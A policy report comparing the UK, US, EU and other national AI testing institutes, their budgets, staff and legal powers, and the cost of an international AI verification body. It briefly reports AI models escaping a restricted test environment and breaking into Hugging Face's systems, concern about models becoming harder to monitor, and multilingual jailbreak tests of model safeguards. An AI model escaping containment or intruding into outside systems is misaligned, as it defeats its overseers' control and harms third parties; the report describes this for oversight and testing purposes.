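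Ministers were undecided for much of the year. In early October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. A few days later, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government also said it would consider how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses. It planned to support efforts to verify companies' claims about how they develop and test their systems.

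On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them, with detailed rules to follow after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it much more broadly, saying it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and punish those that refused.

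Smith accepts that the government has a role in reducing AI risks but objects that it introduced the clause late, leaving Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. This is a fair complaint about such a broad power, particularly if ministers intend to settle the details later. It justifies more scrutiny, but Parliament could still decide after a longer debate that the power was necessary.

Smith also fears that companies would delay releasing their best models in Britain, which depends on American and Chinese developers. British businesses would then have to wait for tools that could help them find and fix security flaws. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU.

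These figures show that companies hold back models from some markets, but they are weak evidence about compulsory testing. Britain had no general law on the safety of advanced AI when 7% of releases were late or missing there, so other rules or commercial decisions must have been the cause. The EU has such a law and a higher figure, but its privacy and competition rules may account for some of the difference. Companies would be most likely to hold back models from Britain if it required a long test that no other large market required. A fixed deadline for the institute to finish its work would reduce that risk.

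Legal powers could also damage the institute's current cooperation with companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as following a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. An engineer may speak more openly to a tester who wants to fix a weakness than to an official who could fine the company for it. The government could reduce this problem by giving enforcement to a separate regulator and leaving technical advice to the institute, but companies would still know that the regulator might act on what the testers found.

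The case for giving the institute some legal right of access is stronger than the case for making it a regulator. Most companies may continue to cooperate voluntarily, but a company is most likely to refuse when it is in a hurry or expects a bad result. A narrow power to require access and incident reports would cover such refusals without making the institute license every model.

The institute would also need enough skilled staff to use any new powers. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that early laws to protect children in Britain's factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 the state created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The institute has far more staff per leading AI company than the inspectorate had per mill, but it has to judge products that change every few months.

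Enforcing rules abroad would be even harder. The committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could penalize a company's local business or keep its product off the British market, but neither would do much about a model that a foreign company had released openly, because users could copy it and run it themselves. The committee is therefore gathering evidence on an international convention on AI safety, and the government hopes to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027.

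## The US center for testing AI models

Congress allowed the US center at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The Trump administration asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, but Congress has not passed a full-year budget for the center's parent agency. The center needs companies' consent to test models they keep private. It has had no permanent director since July 2026, and it has stopped publishing its research.

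### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its first budget was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial reference page. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It also tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the UK institute.

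The institute did not take part in an international AI summit in Paris in early 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. That May, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), a draft press release would have renamed it but left its responsibilities largely the same. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which dropped the word "safety".

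The institute had no power to limit anyone, since companies took part voluntarily. Lutnick still promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. The rebrand mattered more for what the center would study than for companies.

The Department of Commerce kept the center within NIST and told it to work with the defense, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. The center tests whether AI systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American systems with those of rival countries and looks for backdoors in foreign models. It is also supposed to oppose foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome for American companies. This could conflict with its testing, because a finding that an American model is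 dangerous could strengthen the case for such rules.

In the fall of 2026 the center got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The mandate on the center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, closely follows the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI". So the new name does not mean that the center tests only systems more capable than people.

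Under this mandate, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests. It needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released openly on 16 June 2026 and the center assessed that year. The most advanced American models usually can't be downloaded, so the center depends on developers for access to the models that matter most for its work on dangerous capabilities.

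### The budget for fiscal 2026

Congress settled the center's fiscal 2026 budget in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. The House passed the spending bill 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. The agreement gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of that for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

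The first phrase sets a minimum and the second a maximum. NIST could give the center less than $10 million without breaking the agreement, as long as it spent at least $55 million on AI as a whole. It budgeted $56 million for AI, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

The center's maximum funding has not risen since its first budget, so inflation has reduced what the center can buy. The maximum is less than 1% of NIST's $1.85 billion total for 2026. That total included $663 million for one-time projects chosen by members of Congress, 66 times as much as the center could receive. Congress was therefore not short of money for NIST when it set the center's limit.

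For comparisons with other countries, $10 million is a better figure than $56 million, because the rest of NIST's AI money pays for work such as general guidance on managing AI risks, which many companies use but which does not test particular models. The lower figure may still understate the center's resources, because other NIST staff can help it without charging its budget.

### Staff and outside help

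NIST counts staff for all its AI work together, and in fiscal 2026 it had 93 AI positions, equivalent to 82 people working full time. If the center's share of the positions matched its share of the money, it would have about 17.

Another estimate comes from NIST's plans for 2027, which include 34 new AI positions in a $16.1 million expansion, or about $472,000 per position. That is far more than a salary because it also covers costs such as computing and contracts. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 21 positions. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest the budget would pay for about 20 people, compared with more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute.

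The center may be able to use more staff and equipment than its budget pays for, because its mandate allows it to develop and run tests with other agencies. The Energy Department could be especially useful because its national laboratories have large computers and experience with weapons. The center leads only unclassified evaluations, so other agencies presumably pay for classified testing.

NIST reports that the center has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, evaluate AI systems during purchasing. This could give the center some influence, since a company that wants government customers has a reason to cooperate. But staff who check products for federal offices have less time to study the most dangerous capabilities of new models.

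Unlike Britain's institute, the center has no announced right to priority use of a national supercomputer. In 2026 Congress provided $30 million, three times the center's maximum budget, for a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. The money went through the National Science Foundation and was not meant for government testing.

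### The budget for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to expand the center while cutting NIST's total budget by more than half, partly by ending the one-time projects. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, puts the center's proposed budget at $27 million. The existing $10 million plus the planned increase of $16.1 million is about $26 million, and pay and price adjustments probably account for the difference.

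About $11 million of the increase would go to testing American and foreign systems for abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of advanced models, and promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". Testers can measure whether a model helps someone attack a computer network, but whether it reflects American values is partly a political judgment. Funding evaluations and the promotion of values through one budget item could make it harder for the center to persuade people that its technical findings are impartial.

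The House Appropriations Committee sent its version of the spending bill, *H.R. 8845* (2026), to the full House in May. The bill provides $725 million for NIST's research programs, excluding local projects, according to the committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. This is $119 million less than in 2026 and about $4 million less than the administration requested. Under that total, the House could give the center its full increase only by cutting other NIST research, much as the administration proposed.

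The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its own bill on 12 November, and the two chambers would still have to agree on a final version. In 2026 they set the center's limit in a statement accompanying the final agreement, so the total for NIST's research in either chamber's bill does not determine what the center will get.

Neither bill had become law by early December. A temporary spending law funded the government until 11 December. *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (Cole, 2026) proposed extending it to 19 March 2027. The proposal included full-year budgets for Congress, military construction and veterans, but not for the Commerce Department.

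Such temporary laws generally continue the previous year's rate of spending and do not allow agencies to start new programs. If the center stayed at its 2026 rate until 19 March, it would have less than $5 million for almost half the fiscal year. The center would also have difficulty hiring permanent staff for an expansion that Congress might later refuse to fund.

### Authorization and appropriation

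Congress usually funds a program in two steps. An authorization is a law that establishes a program or sets out its duties, and it often names the amount that Congress may provide. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency spend money from the Treasury. Even if Congress authorized $20 million a year for the center, the committees that write the spending bills could keep its funding at $10 million.

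A law authorizing the center could still help. The executive branch created the center and has renamed it twice, and a later administration might close or move it. Under such a law, an administration would need Congress to abolish the center. The center's duties would also be harder to change, which would make long-term hiring easier to plan.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would do this. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

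The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called the $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure but did not want the issue to endanger the bill's progress. He promised to work with the sponsors on the amount.

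| Proposal or law | Center's money per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 spending law | Up to $10 million | In force |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million authorized | Approved by committee, June 2026 |
| Administration's 2027 request | $27 million | Awaiting a full-year budget |
| Obernolte's amendment | $100 million authorized | Withdrawn |

The bill would authorize less than the administration had requested two months earlier. At NIST's planned cost per new position, $20 million would pay for about 42 positions and $100 million for about 210. The $100 million would also exceed the UK institute's planned budget, at least as it stood before the October increase.

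The committee postponed the question of money but added to the center's work. According to the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup*, members approved amendments on standards for AI agents, research into how models reach their answers, and assessment of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research themselves. The last task is particularly demanding because much of the evidence is inside the companies. The sponsor of a fourth amendment, on assessing risks to children, withdrew it.

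The bill also caps the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, but withdrew that amendment too because the right number was not yet clear. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because if Congress raised the center's funding to $100 million but kept a low limit on experts, the center might have to spend much of the increase on contractors.

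Obernolte acknowledged that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the full House. The cost is hard to estimate partly because nobody has defined how much testing the center must do. The IAEA's agreements with states determine which material its inspectors must check, and its own standards set how often. The US center can test two models a year or twenty, and spend days or months on each.

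This uncertainty is a reason to revise the budget regularly, but it is not a reason to choose $20 million over a larger figure. When Congress cannot estimate a program's cost, it sometimes authorizes "such sums as may be necessary." Doing so here would let the spending committees set the amount each year. They would need a plan from the center showing how many models it intended to test, how thoroughly, and with what staff and computers.

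Other bills would also put the center into law. S. 3952 has been before the U.S. Congress since senators introduced it in February. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft, is much broader. It would establish the center, override many state AI laws and set safety rules for advanced models. Combining these subjects might win votes from members who want national rules, but a dispute over state powers could then delay the center's legislation.

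### Proposals from outside government

In April, 26 organizations asked House leaders to increase both the $55 million for NIST's AI work and the center's $10 million. The signatories of *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) range from AI safety groups to the software company Workday, which shows that support for a larger center extends beyond people worried about catastrophic risks. The organizations argued that better measurement would build public trust and help American companies compete, but they did not propose an amount.

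OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company may have its own reasons to want a capable federal tester, especially one that cannot block its products. But public funding protects the center's independence better than fees from the companies whose models it tests.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research center that the Commerce Department would sponsor and an outside organization would run. The laboratory would study AI security risks, help develop international standards and support controls on technology exports. The federation argues that no existing federal institution combines the necessary flexibility, scale and technical depth.

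The government already uses this arrangement for many of its national laboratories. Such a laboratory can usually pay more than the civil service and hire faster, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff. A new one would need contracts, secure offices and computers, so setting it up would probably take longer than expanding the existing center. Congress could expand the center first and decide whether to create a laboratory once it had a better idea of the workload.

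### Leadership and publication

The center had two directors in 2026. The administration hired the first in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and later worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said the appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

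NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of the center. Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate confirmed in May, also has to run the rest of NIST, which has more than 2,700 positions. In July, Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The center still had none in November, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Other staff had also left.

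By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Earlier in the year it had issued technical guidance, including a paper on the statistics of AI evaluations. The most recent assessment on its web page covered the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

The center may have continued testing models without publishing the results, but the public can no longer see whether it is finding serious problems in American models. The administration's budget request, written in April, included money for publishing evaluations, so a lack of interest among officials at that time is unlikely to explain why results aren't being published.

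### Independence from the White House

The Associated Press also reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center, so the exact arrangement remains unclear.

Critics fear that the White House could politicize technical decisions, or that the center might soften or withhold findings to please the AI industry. These decisions could affect protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped the government would rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

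Others reply that a closer connection to the president could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office inside NIST may struggle to get attention from large departments or the heads of AI companies, and a call from the White House could help. The argument about money is weaker, because the administration had already requested $27 million in April and Congress has yet to approve the increase.

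A testing body can work close to a head of government without losing its independence. In 2026, Britain openly moved its institute to the department that supports the prime minister, and the institute continued to publish some of its results. The US arrangement is harder to defend because it is informal and the center has stopped publishing. If officials altered a finding, outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

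A clear legal mandate and regular publication would reduce this risk even if the center stayed close to the White House. Congress could also require the center to give its full results to selected committees when it could not publish them safely.

The center's role may soon become more important. In September Trump asked leading AI companies to do "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. The administration has not said how it will check that they do it. If it gave that job to the center, the staff would have to verify companies' promises as well as test their models. To verify the promises, they would need access to internal records that the companies can currently withhold.

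## The EU AI Office and the other national institutes

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from AI companies and test their models without their consent, which the British and American institutes cannot do. If a company refuses, the European Commission, which the office is part of, can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. About 40 of the office's 140 staff work on the safety of the most advanced models. The other national institutes cannot fine anyone, and several are networks of existing laboratories, which makes their budgets hard to identify.

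### Who works at the AI Office

The Commission created the office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD, some months before the EU's AI Act entered into force. The office is a directorate of DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy. It also promotes AI research and European AI companies, so its total staff is not comparable with that of a testing institute.

The AI Office's staff has grown from more than 125, according to an older European Commission web page, to more than 140. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, gave the newer figure to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce rules on advanced models. She said the safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández).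 Other counts of the unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in late July, and the New York Times gave about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

The safety unit shares enforcement of the Act with a unit for regulation and compliance, which supplies much of the legal work. Together the two employ 71 people, about half the office's staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). That total is the better measure of enforcement as a whole, but the safety unit's staff of about 40 is more comparable to the technical staff of other institutes.

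The Commission expects to add about 40 people to these units during 2027, which would raise the total to about 111. The hiring depends on the EU's budget for 2027 and its long-term budget for 2028–2034, according to the Commission's recruitment notice, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The new staff will also include lawyers, paralegals and operations specialists, so the number of people who can test a model will grow by fewer than 40.

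The terms of employment may put off some of the best candidates. Contracts last one year at first and six years at most. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass the EU's selection tests. The citizenship rule excludes most American and British specialists, and many of the people who know how to test advanced models work in those two countries. Because of the six-year limit, the office will have to keep replacing experienced staff, even those who want to stay.

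The office still recruited early hires from Oxford University, Google and the UK institute, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Senior posts took much longer to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until July 2026.

A report by Pour Demain, a nonprofit that campaigns for full enforcement of the Act, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If the 2027 recruitment succeeds and all 111 people count toward that target, the office will still be about 50 short.

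### Budget and outside testers

The office's budget is hard to separate from that of DG CONNECT, which employs its staff. Transformer gives an early figure of €46.5 million (about $54 million) and contrasts it with the £100 million that Britain set aside for its taskforce in 2023. The €46.5 million figure is second-hand and predates the office's enforcement powers, so it is a poor guide to its current spending.

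The money for outside testing is clearer. The office offered contracts worth up to €9.08 million in six parts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of them each deal with one kind of risk. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the amounts:

| Subject of contract | Maximum value, € million |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.8 |
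| Cyberattacks | 2.0 |
| Loss of human control over AI | 1.8 |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.2 |
| Risks to society, and a sixth contract | 2.28 |

The last row is what remains of the €9.08 million after the other four.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, won the contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its announcement, describes three years of work with two partners and three subcontractors. The group will hold workshops with the AI Office to determine how someone might use AI to make such a weapon and when the risk becomes unacceptable. It will then develop tests for those scenarios, try to get dangerous help from leading models, and brief the Commission on new models and incidents.

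If the contract is worth the full €1.8 million, it provides six organizations with €600,000 a year for three years, enough to pay perhaps four to six full-time specialists. They could produce a good set of tests, but the money would not cover a thorough examination of every important model companies release in that time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what the EU spends on supervising AI companies. If each of the 71 staff costs between €100,000 and €160,000 a year, including overheads, the two units cost €7 million to €11 million. Spreading the €9.08 million over three years adds €3 million a year. The total of €10 million to €14 million a year ($12 million to $17 million) is somewhat more than the US center's maximum of $10 million and far below the UK institute's £60 million. The estimate leaves out computing, which may be a large expense if the office runs many tests itself.

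### What the office can demand

The office's strongest powers concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. All companies providing these models in the EU must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions cyberattacks, loss of control and biological weapons among these risks.

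To enforce these duties, the office usually starts by asking for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to test the model itself after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The article also allows tests to investigate a systemic risk, particularly when the office's scientific panel of 60 independent experts raises an alert. If the office finds a violation or a serious risk, it can require the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A company may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

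The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of detailed rules from July, is meant to stop companies from deciding what testers see. Besides asking to send a model questions, the Commission can request its source code, its weights (the numbers that the model learned in training), the computers that run it and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company must provide this access quickly and without technical restrictions that would spoil the test.

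The Commission has the right to require a company to switch off logs of what the testers do. Otherwise, the company could read the test questions and might train its next model to pass them. The UK institute has no comparable right.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but they must be independent of the company whose model they test. In judging independence, the Commission has to consider shared owners, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies during at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible but may be hard to satisfy. Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to test the most advanced models as even smaller than the office's own staff, and many of those people have worked for the companies.

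A company that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a limit of only 1% for companies that withhold information or access, but the European Commission's *Article 101* applies the 3% limit to withheld information too, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies it to refusing access to a model.

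Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Before then, it can issue an urgent temporary order that keeps a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence points to a violation.

The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarizes. The exemption left it unclear whether the Act covered an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The temporary order does not fully close this gap, because the Commission needs evidence of a violation to issue one and may know little about a model that a company uses only internally.

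### The first months of enforcement

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, described the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and took the requests as a sign that the office now expected companies to be ready.

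*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had recently had, where those incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The British and American institutes could ask the same questions, but the companies would be free not to answer.

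In an open letter that month, Pour Demain, two other organizations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the European Council, made up of the member states' leaders, to ensure full enforcement of the Act. They wanted the EU to follow up the Commission's requests for information with tests of models and, where necessary, fines. They pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check these, such as those about how much compute a company had used and what its internal tests had found.

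The EU AI Office is closer to doing verification, as opposed to model evaluation, than any other AI body in this comparison, because the AI Act gives companies specific duties and the office can demand evidence that they have met them. But when the office requests documents, it still relies on the company to describe its own conduct. To find out whether the description is true, the office would need engineers who can check it against the company's records and computers.

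Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. A slow start does not necessarily mean that the office will stay passive. Christoph compares it with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened cases against several large platforms soon after the act's rules began to apply, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. But the team enforcing that act had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

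The office's workload has also grown. Under amendments that took effect on 27 July, it alone supervises AI products when the same company makes both the product and the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The same staff may therefore have to handle both a model that could help someone make a weapon and a complaint about an unlabeled deepfake. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help it find violations but will take staff time.

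### The other national institutes

Most figures for the eight other institutes come from founding announcements in 2024 and 2025, and governments may have changed the budgets since.

In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, or about $7.3 million a year. The National Research Council, a government research body, does part of the work, and outside scientists do part of it through grants. Australia announced A$29.9 million ($19.5 million) in late 2025 for an institute within its industry department. If that covers four years, the usual period in Australian budgets, it comes to about $4.9 million a year. Neither institute can compel a company to provide a model.

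The institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore are part of existing organizations. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity. The institute publishes guides to testing AI systems and takes part in joint tests. Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation and imposes no fines.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at a state-funded electronics research institute and planned a staff of about 30. It has a firmer legal basis than most because the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute. The science ministry enforces the law. The maximum fine is ₩30 million (about $22,000), which is negligible for a large AI company. The EU's maximum is at least about 800 times as high.

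Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The center had received S$50 million ($39 million) in 2022 for research into trustworthy technology in general, including ways to share data without revealing private information, so the sum overstates what Singapore spends on testing advanced AI models.

India, France and China chose looser arrangements. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that would work through universities and other partners. It belongs to the "safe and trusted" part of the national AI program. That part had ₹204.6 million for five years, which is about $430,000 a year, or 0.2% of the whole program's budget. The partners probably add much more through their own laboratories and salaries.

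France's institute, INESIA, also dates from January 2025. It coordinates four existing bodies, which cover cybersecurity, computer science research, industrial measurement and the regulation of digital platforms. The French government did not create a new legal entity, and the experts remain employees of their own organizations. This let France start quickly with experienced people, but they also have other work.

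The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links universities, state research institutes and laboratories, some of which test models. It represents China in discussions with foreign institutes but is not a regulator. The government controls AI services separately through the Cyberspace Administration, which since 2023 has required security assessments and registration for many chatbots before the public can use them. These checks deal largely with political content, so they do not replace tests of dangerous capabilities, but they give the state more control over releases than the association's lack of regulatory power suggests.

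A blank in the table means that no separate figure is available. It does not mean zero.

| Institute | Money | Per year, $ million | Staff | Tests models itself | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €9.08 million for outside testing, about three years | 3.5 | 71 in the two enforcement units | Has the power; also uses contractors | AI Act; can demand access, and the Commission can fine |
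| Japan | | | | Yes, including joint tests | Part of a public agency; no power to compel |
| South Korea | | | About 30 planned in 2024 | Yes | AI Basic Act; the ministry enforces |
| Singapore | S$50 million for the host center | | | Yes | University center; no power to compel |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7.3 | | Partly, with research partners | Government program; no power to compel |
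| Australia | A$29.9 million | 4.9 if over four years | | Yes, in joint tests | Part of a ministry; no power to compel |
| India | ₹204.6 million over five years for a wider program | 0.4 | | Mainly through partners | Government program; no power to compel |
| France | | | | Through four member bodies | No separate legal entity |
| China | | | | Through member laboratories | Association; separate regulators control releases |

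The yearly column adds up to about $16 million, but the total means very little. The EU figure covers only contractors, Canada's includes research grants and administration, and India's covers other projects besides the institute. The French and Chinese laboratories do real testing but add nothing to the total, because they are funded from the budgets of the organizations that own them.

Staff numbers have the same problem. Someone from a French measurement laboratory might spend one day a week on INESIA's work, and counting that person as a full employee would overstate their contribution fivefold. Excluding everyone on loan would leave INESIA with almost no staff. Full-time equivalents, which convert hours worked into a number of full-time staff, would be the best unit, but the institutes would have to record and publish those hours.

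### The international network

Most of these institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its founding members, who first met in San Francisco in November 2024, were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China and India were not among them. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety", as the US center's new name does.

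The network has a narrower purpose than the IAEA or the CTBTO. Its members are developing shared approaches to testing and documentation, according to Christoph, and have no agreement that lets them inspect one another's companies. It was set up without its own budget, laboratories or inspectors. Members pay for their own staff, and Britain coordinates the work.

The joint tests are the clearest product of this cooperation. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's openly released model Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages and its tendency to invent facts when summarizing. The main aim was to see whether different teams would get similar results. Small differences in how they ran a test could change the score, so two countries might disagree about a model even when both had tested it competently.

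Singapore and Japan led the second test, which covered ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts were requests for help with crimes, private information or copyrighted material, and some included tricks to get past the safeguards. The safeguards were on average somewhat weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against the tricks. The teams also used an AI model to grade the answers and found that people still had to check its grades.

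These results support a division of labor among institutes. A British or American team could hire translators, but it would have trouble judging whether an answer in Telugu was dangerous or merely odd. Even a small institute can contribute if its staff speak a language that no one at the larger ones does.

The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. One part examined whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and another measured their hacking skills. Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because testers have to examine each step as well as the final answer. For example, an agent might refuse a fraudulent request after looking up the victim's details. Settings such as the number of attempts also affect the results, so institutes need to agree on them before comparing scores.

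All three exercises aimed mainly to improve testing methods, and the first two used models that anyone could download. A joint test of an unreleased model would be more useful to governments but much harder to arrange, because the company would have to trust every participating institute with access and the US government might object to sharing the model. After giving the UK institute access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also offered it to the EU's cybersecurity agency, Pisonero Hernández reports. The company made these decisions country by country, and the other institutes had no right to see the model as members of the network.

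## What an international AI verification body might cost

No international body checks whether states keep agreements about AI. Researchers have written far more about how such a body could work than about what it would cost. A rough calculation from their figures puts the cost at about $60 million to $7 billion a year, depending mainly on how many monitoring devices the body would need. Much of the technology is unfinished, and one company estimates that only about 15 engineers worldwide were developing it full time in August 2026.

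### From an "IAEA for AI" to the Manchester Compact

In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, both proposed an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA. Afina and Lewis soon objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that nuclear technology and AI are very different. Altman repeated the call at a 2026 summit in New Delhi, according to *Sam Altman calls for "IAEA for AI" at global summit* (Kalak, 2026).

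Supporters use the phrase "IAEA for AI" for quite different institutions. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage describes an agency that would track the supply of AI chips closely enough to know where the biggest data centers are, and could inspect them. Brundage also argues that such an agency could not prevent every international crisis over AI, citing Iran as the reason.

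In May 2026 OpenAI supported a US-led body, with China as a member, to coordinate AI safety, standards and oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a body could write standards and exchange information without sending inspectors into data centers. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) urged governments to start building a global agency at UN meetings in Geneva in July 2026.

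The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has much stronger checks. A "Coalition Technical Body" would verify compliance, and the United States and China would each run a separate verification effort based on their intelligence agencies. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. This might reassure two rivals who did not trust an international staff, but other members could hesitate to share secrets that would be passed to both governments.

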